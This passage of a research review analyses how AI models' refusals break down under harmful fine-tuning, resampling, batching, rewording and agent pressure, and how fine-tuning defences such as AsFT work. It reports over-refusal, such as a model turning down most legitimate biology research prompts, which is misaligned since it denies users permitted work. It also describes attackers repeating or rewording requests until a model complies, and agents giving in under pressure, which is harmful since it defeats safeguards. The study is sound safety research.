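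The model's growing confidence in refusing could explain much of the flattening. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from the squared gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which in the two-response example is (1 − p)²s². Raising the probability of refusing from 50% to 95% makes this 100 times smaller without changing s. After fine-tuning, the curvature in part of the last layer rose 11-fold. A fall in the probability of refusing from 95% to 83% would produce the same rise. Confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the middle layers became even flatter, and a change in p alone would scale the curvature of every layer by the same factor.

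Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. In support, they found that signs of refusal still built up through the layers, but signs of compliance overtook them. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any weights, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. Methods that keep the loss flat during fine-tuning helped with small datasets but less with larger ones.

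### Limiting the direction of fine-tuning

If the direction of an update matters more than its length, a defence could restrict the direction. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the alignment direction, which is the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its base version without safety training. They measured how far three models could move along this direction, and along the direction of a harmful fine-tuning run, before becoming unsafe.

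| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 | 67 |

During fine-tuning, AsFT penalises the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 35.5% of malicious instructions on average, compared with 6.9% after AsFT and 10.8% with Lisa, the best of the other defences. Average task accuracy was also higher with AsFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 65.6% compared with 63.1%.

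It is less certain why the penalty on perpendicular movement helps than that it does. Yang and colleagues describe the perpendicular directions as harmful, but nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and models tolerate large random changes. If the alignment direction is one among millions, the penalty covers almost the whole update and may work mainly by keeping it small. They found that penalising only movement along the alignment direction did not help, which fits both explanations. Lisa also limits how far the weights drift, but penalising only the length of the update would test more directly whether its direction matters.

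## Refusals and safe conduct under changes of prompt, sampling and task

A model's refusals can change even when its weights stay fixed, because the user words a request differently, the model draws different tokens at random, or the server rounds numbers differently. A model that acts as an agent, carrying out tasks step by step, also has to stay safe on tasks it never saw in training.

### Refusal as a decision with a margin

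Suppose the first token of a response settles whether a model refuses or complies. Let m be the gap between the two logits, positive when refusing is ahead. (Real responses are messier, since a model can change course halfway or help only in part.) With greedy decoding, this simplified model refuses whenever m is above 0. If it samples at temperature T, it complies with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

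| Margin m | Complies, T = 0.3 | Complies, T = 1 | Five responses disagree, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 38% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 12% | 47% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 3% |

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes making the refusal decision greedily and sampling only afterwards, so that a high temperature cannot override a positive margin.

A flip rate depends on the test requests as well as the model. Borderline requests often have small margins, so a high flip rate on a collection of them need not indicate brittleness. Changing the wording of a request may also change the intended behaviour g, as when "including" replaces "except". If the same prompt gets different decisions in different runs, g has not changed and so cannot justify the flips. These flips are harmless only if g permits both complying and refusing, as it may for a request for one verse of a recent song.

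### Random seeds and temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

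| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

These rates would be higher with more seeds. If each response independently had a 1% chance of getting an unusual label, about 5% of requests would flip in five runs and 63% in 100 runs.

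Larsen also measured how often a single run agrees with the most common label for the same request. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, agreement was 92.5% over all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Taking the majority of three runs raised overall agreement to 95.1%. Larsen calls the most common label the ground truth, but it is only the model's usual behaviour, so a model that complied with every harmful request would score 100%.

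Most of the unstable requests concerned copyright. Larsen counts a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label, and 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable. That is about 100 requests, while no model had more than about 125 unstable requests in total. The exact share is uncertain because the counts for separate categories add up to slightly more than this total. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. People also disagree about how much of a copyrighted text a model may reproduce, so many of the copyright flips probably occurred where g is unclear.

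The flip rate also depends on how responses are labelled. Over all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped on average, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as refusal. More than half of the requests that flipped therefore moved only between partial help and refusal.

Larsen warns that an attacker can repeat a refused request until the model complies. Among the 454 pairs of a request and a model with at least one compliant response, the median number of attempts needed was two, so for half of these pairs the model complied in about half of its runs or more. Such requests have a margin near zero or on the side of compliance, which makes them poor examples of firm refusals that failed by chance.

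### Flips at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching can still change which token a model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrote identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 17.6%.

The judge caused some of the flips. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times, yet the judge, which sampled at temperature 1, gave mixed labels on nine of these requests. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of this model's 81 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives only one or two of 45 flips. The estimate for Qwen is rough, because requests that always get identical responses may be unusually easy or hard to label.

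Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also repeated greedy runs in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 12% and 58% of the responses were identical when repeated, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed. They attribute the changes to batch composition.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested that explanation directly on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels under automatic scoring. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the others were still refusals, but worded differently. Correcting for this lowers the rate to about 0.16%.

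Kadadekar reran 55 of the candidate cases with ordinary kernels and with batch-invariant ones. The ordinary kernels changed 22 labels and the batch-invariant ones changed none. This is strong evidence that rounding caused those 22 flips, although a single reviewer made the hand corrections and all three models are small.

Larsen's 5% to 12% is higher than 0.16% partly because Larsen counts a request if any of five responses differs, uses three labels, and includes the judge's errors. A closer comparison is the share of single runs at temperature 0 that disagreed with the most common label, which was only 1.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

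*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses to each prompt and reports that about 5.5% were unsafe at temperature 0. That average alone does not show instability, since it would be the same if 5.5% of the prompts produced unsafe responses every time and the rest never did.

Kadadekar also looked for a way to predict which models are fragile. Across 15 models, the share of outputs whose text changed with the batch correlated at 0.91 with the share of safety labels that changed. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a label can change only if the text does. Measuring text changes is still useful for screening models, since comparing two texts requires no judge. Kadadekar detected no relation between fragility and the type of safety training.

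### Rewording and the category of request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took requests that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused and reworded each one 25 times. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. The table gives the share of rewordings that got full or partial help.

| Category of request | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
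| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 4.4% | 5.1% |

The category mattered more than the style of rewording. But 16.0% and 24.0% are exactly 4 and 6 out of 25, so the first row could come from a single original request. Some rewordings also asked for less detail, which may have changed whether helping was acceptable.

All the flips came from a minority of requests close to the boundary, as the margin picture predicts. If every rewording had the same independent chance of success, 74% of GPT-4.1's original requests would have had at least one success in 25 rewordings, but only 31.8% did. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures are 67% and 27.7%.

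### Measurements on newer models

The best evidence on repeated runs of 2026 models comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In August 2026, Jordan sent prompts from ten public test collections to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then drew four new responses to every prompt that a model had refused, except the clearly harmful ones. Depending on the model, the four new responses included both refusals and other responses for 1.9% to 15.0% of these prompts. The true share of prompts with mixed responses is somewhat higher, because this count omits prompts that a model refused at first and then answered all four times.

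Jordan then took 265 prompts with mixed verdicts that had asked for usable content, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten prompts every time, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference. Such a large change in behaviour is plausibly correct here, because requests for an explanation and for usable content can deserve different decisions. But Jordan did not test rewordings that still asked for usable content, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the change in wording.

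In another test, in which g did not change, Jordan asked nine models 60 opinion questions, such as which institution in some class deserves a particular criticism, and in some conversations put a harmless factual question first. Answering the factual question first made models less likely to answer the opinion question, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of answers fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. Many of the questions had small margins because Jordan had chosen ones that Claude Opus 5 sometimes refused. The effect did not appear on prompts from the public collections.

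Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found an even clearer case of brittleness. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless choice between a gamble and a sure payment in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, and in 1% when the sure payment came first. In the simplified model above, at temperature 1, swapping the options would have moved the margin by about 6.7. Order had no such effect on most of the other 2026 models they tested. For each model, they measured the sure payment it treated as equivalent to a 50% chance of 20 tokens, the units of an imaginary game. Swapping the options changed this payment by 0.95 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and did not change it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

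Different decisions under the same model name can also come from different inputs. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudo-scientific text in all 15 runs on the web but never through the API. Web services usually add instructions that the user does not see, which could explain the difference. Hidden instructions less obviously explain why GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs through the API, and in 3 of 20 in a later round.

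A model can refuse consistently and still be wrong to refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 gave different verdicts in six of about 700 matched runs. Version 4.7 refused 23 more prompts in most of its runs and did not stop refusing any. Its refusal rate on legitimate research prompts was 76.6%, up from 32.9% for version 4.5, although the earlier versions already refused all the prompts that *RefusalBench* counts as dual-use. Because all 23 changes were towards refusal, the refusal boundary appears to have shifted, rather than the verdicts becoming noisier.

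Agents that first refuse an unsafe request sometimes carry it out later under continued pressure. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that the rate was at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3.

### Safe control as a map from task to policy

An agent's safe behaviour may also depend on its task in a more complicated way than its ordinary behaviour does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) treat the task as the input to a function whose output is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. They compare the Lipschitz constant of this function with and without safety requirements.

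Their theory uses a standard system from control engineering:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

Here x is the state, such as an aircraft's deviation from its course, u is the action, and w is a disturbance, such as wind. The penalty at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by setting how heavily each deviation is penalised, while R, which sets the penalty for acting, stays fixed. In both cases the best policy multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q).

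The unsafe controller, K_unsafe, minimises the average cost when the disturbances are random with mean zero. The safe controller, K_safe, minimises the cost under the worst disturbance of limited total size. "Unsafe" therefore means only that the controller ignores the worst case. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe)

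where Lip is the Lipschitz constant. Without control, at most a fraction ‖A‖ of a deviation survives each step. ‖B‖ is the greatest strength of the actions, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some action is cheap. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and equals 1 when deviations last longest in the same direction in which actions are strongest and cheapest.

The proof combines an upper bound on Lip(K_unsafe), which holds when ‖A‖ is small enough, with a lower bound on Lip(K_safe). The researchers derive the lower bound only for tasks that split into separate one-dimensional problems, which they can solve exactly. The split requires A, B and D to be symmetric and all four fixed matrices to commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter.

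### Where the theorem separates the two

When α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖A‖), which is above 1 only if ‖A‖ is below 1/6. For larger ‖A‖, the theorem does not show that the safe map is steeper.

A one-dimensional system shows how loose the bound can be. Let the next state be ax + u + w, the cost qx² + u², and the controller u = −kx. The worst disturbance is then a long steady push. It holds the state at w/(1 − a + k), so the cost per step is

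(q + k²)w² / (1 − a + k)²

The best k rises with q as q/(1 − a), with slope 1/(1 − a), until it reaches a, and it stays at a for larger q. The unsafe controller changes fastest near q = 0, where its slope is a/(1 − a²). The ratio of the first Lipschitz constant to the second is therefore exactly (1 + a)/a.

| ‖A‖ | Coefficient in the theorem | Exact ratio in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 21 |
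| 0.10 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 5 |

The safe map can be much steeper even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. Slutzky and colleagues estimated the ratio for random systems with four and eight dimensions, including systems that violated those conditions, and it was consistently above 1.

The theorem's coefficient can be arbitrarily large even though the safe slope stays modest. In the example, the safe slope falls from 1.33 at a = 0.25 to 1.05 at a = 0.05. The ratio of the safe slope to the unsafe slope still grows, because the unsafe slope approaches zero. When deviations disappear on their own, the unsafe controller needs to make almost no correction, whatever the task.

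The safe map is steeper in absolute terms, but neither map is ill-conditioned in this example, because a 1% change in q changes either controller by at most about 1%.

### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

The researchers trained a student network to copy a teacher on some tasks, then compared its actions with the teacher's on new tasks. They used a ten-dimensional linear system, a simulated quadcopter that flew to different targets, and a language-model agent that filled in customer records. One safe quadcopter teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another withstood gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the aircraft's weight.

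The first five rows of the table give the squared error relative to the squared size of the teacher's action, in ten-thousandths. The last two rows give the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's. Errors on training tasks come from situations that the student had not seen.

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
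| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands gusts | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the quadcopter, an error of 145 means that the student's action typically differed from the teacher's by about 12% of the size of the teacher's action, compared with 5% for an error of 25. These errors measure only how closely the student imitated the teacher, not how often it entered a forbidden region.

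Training errors were not always so close. When students learned the matrix K(Q) directly for systems with 20 dimensions, the error on training tasks was already 188 with the safe teacher and 46 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, the error was 1,463 with the safe teacher and 47 with the unsafe one.

The language-model result is the closest to current practice but the hardest to interpret. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without a list of safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data. The student, Llama-3.2-1B, had to infer the rules from examples, whereas a deployed agent would often have such rules in its prompt.

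The scoring also required an exact match, so a correct warning in different words counted as an error. The safe teacher's examples contained about 14% more actions than the unsafe teacher's, so the extra actions made up 12% of the safe teacher's total. If the student got all of these wrong on new tasks and made errors on 16.9% of the rest, its error rate would be 27%, close to the observed 25.9%. The whole gap could therefore come from the warnings, but the error rate does not show whether the student left them out or phrased them differently.

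### From a steeper target to poorer generalisation

We would expect a steep map from tasks to policies to generalise badly. If the student handles a new task by reusing the policy it learned for the nearest training task, a distance d away, that policy can be wrong by as much as Ld, where L is the map's Lipschitz constant. A steeper map therefore needs more closely spaced training tasks for the same guarantee, and the number required rises quickly with the dimension of the task space.

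But this is a worst case, and a steep function can be easy to learn. Two examples are enough to determine a straight line with a slope of 1,000. In the one-dimensional system above, the safe controller is just two straight pieces that meet at a corner. Larger outputs cannot explain the measured gaps either, because the researchers divided the errors by the size of the teacher's actions. In higher dimensions, the safe map may have many corners, where the worst disturbance changes from one kind to another. These corners could matter more than the steepness, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

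Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on earlier work for the link between Lipschitz constants and generalisation. They also note that the theory covers only linear systems with disturbances, not forbidden regions, and that only Q varies between tasks. It assumes unlimited data on the training tasks, and in some cases its coefficient is below 1. Both the theory and the experiments concern imitation, so an agent that learns by acting in its environment might generalise differently.

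If their explanation is right, making the network smoother would not solve the problem, because the correct policy itself changes quickly from task to task. They suggest looking for task representations that simplify the relationship between task and policy, and argue that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. The experiments provide little evidence for the claim about training, because neither varied the number of training tasks to see whether the gap would close. The quadcopter student trained on 30 tasks and the language-model agent on 24.
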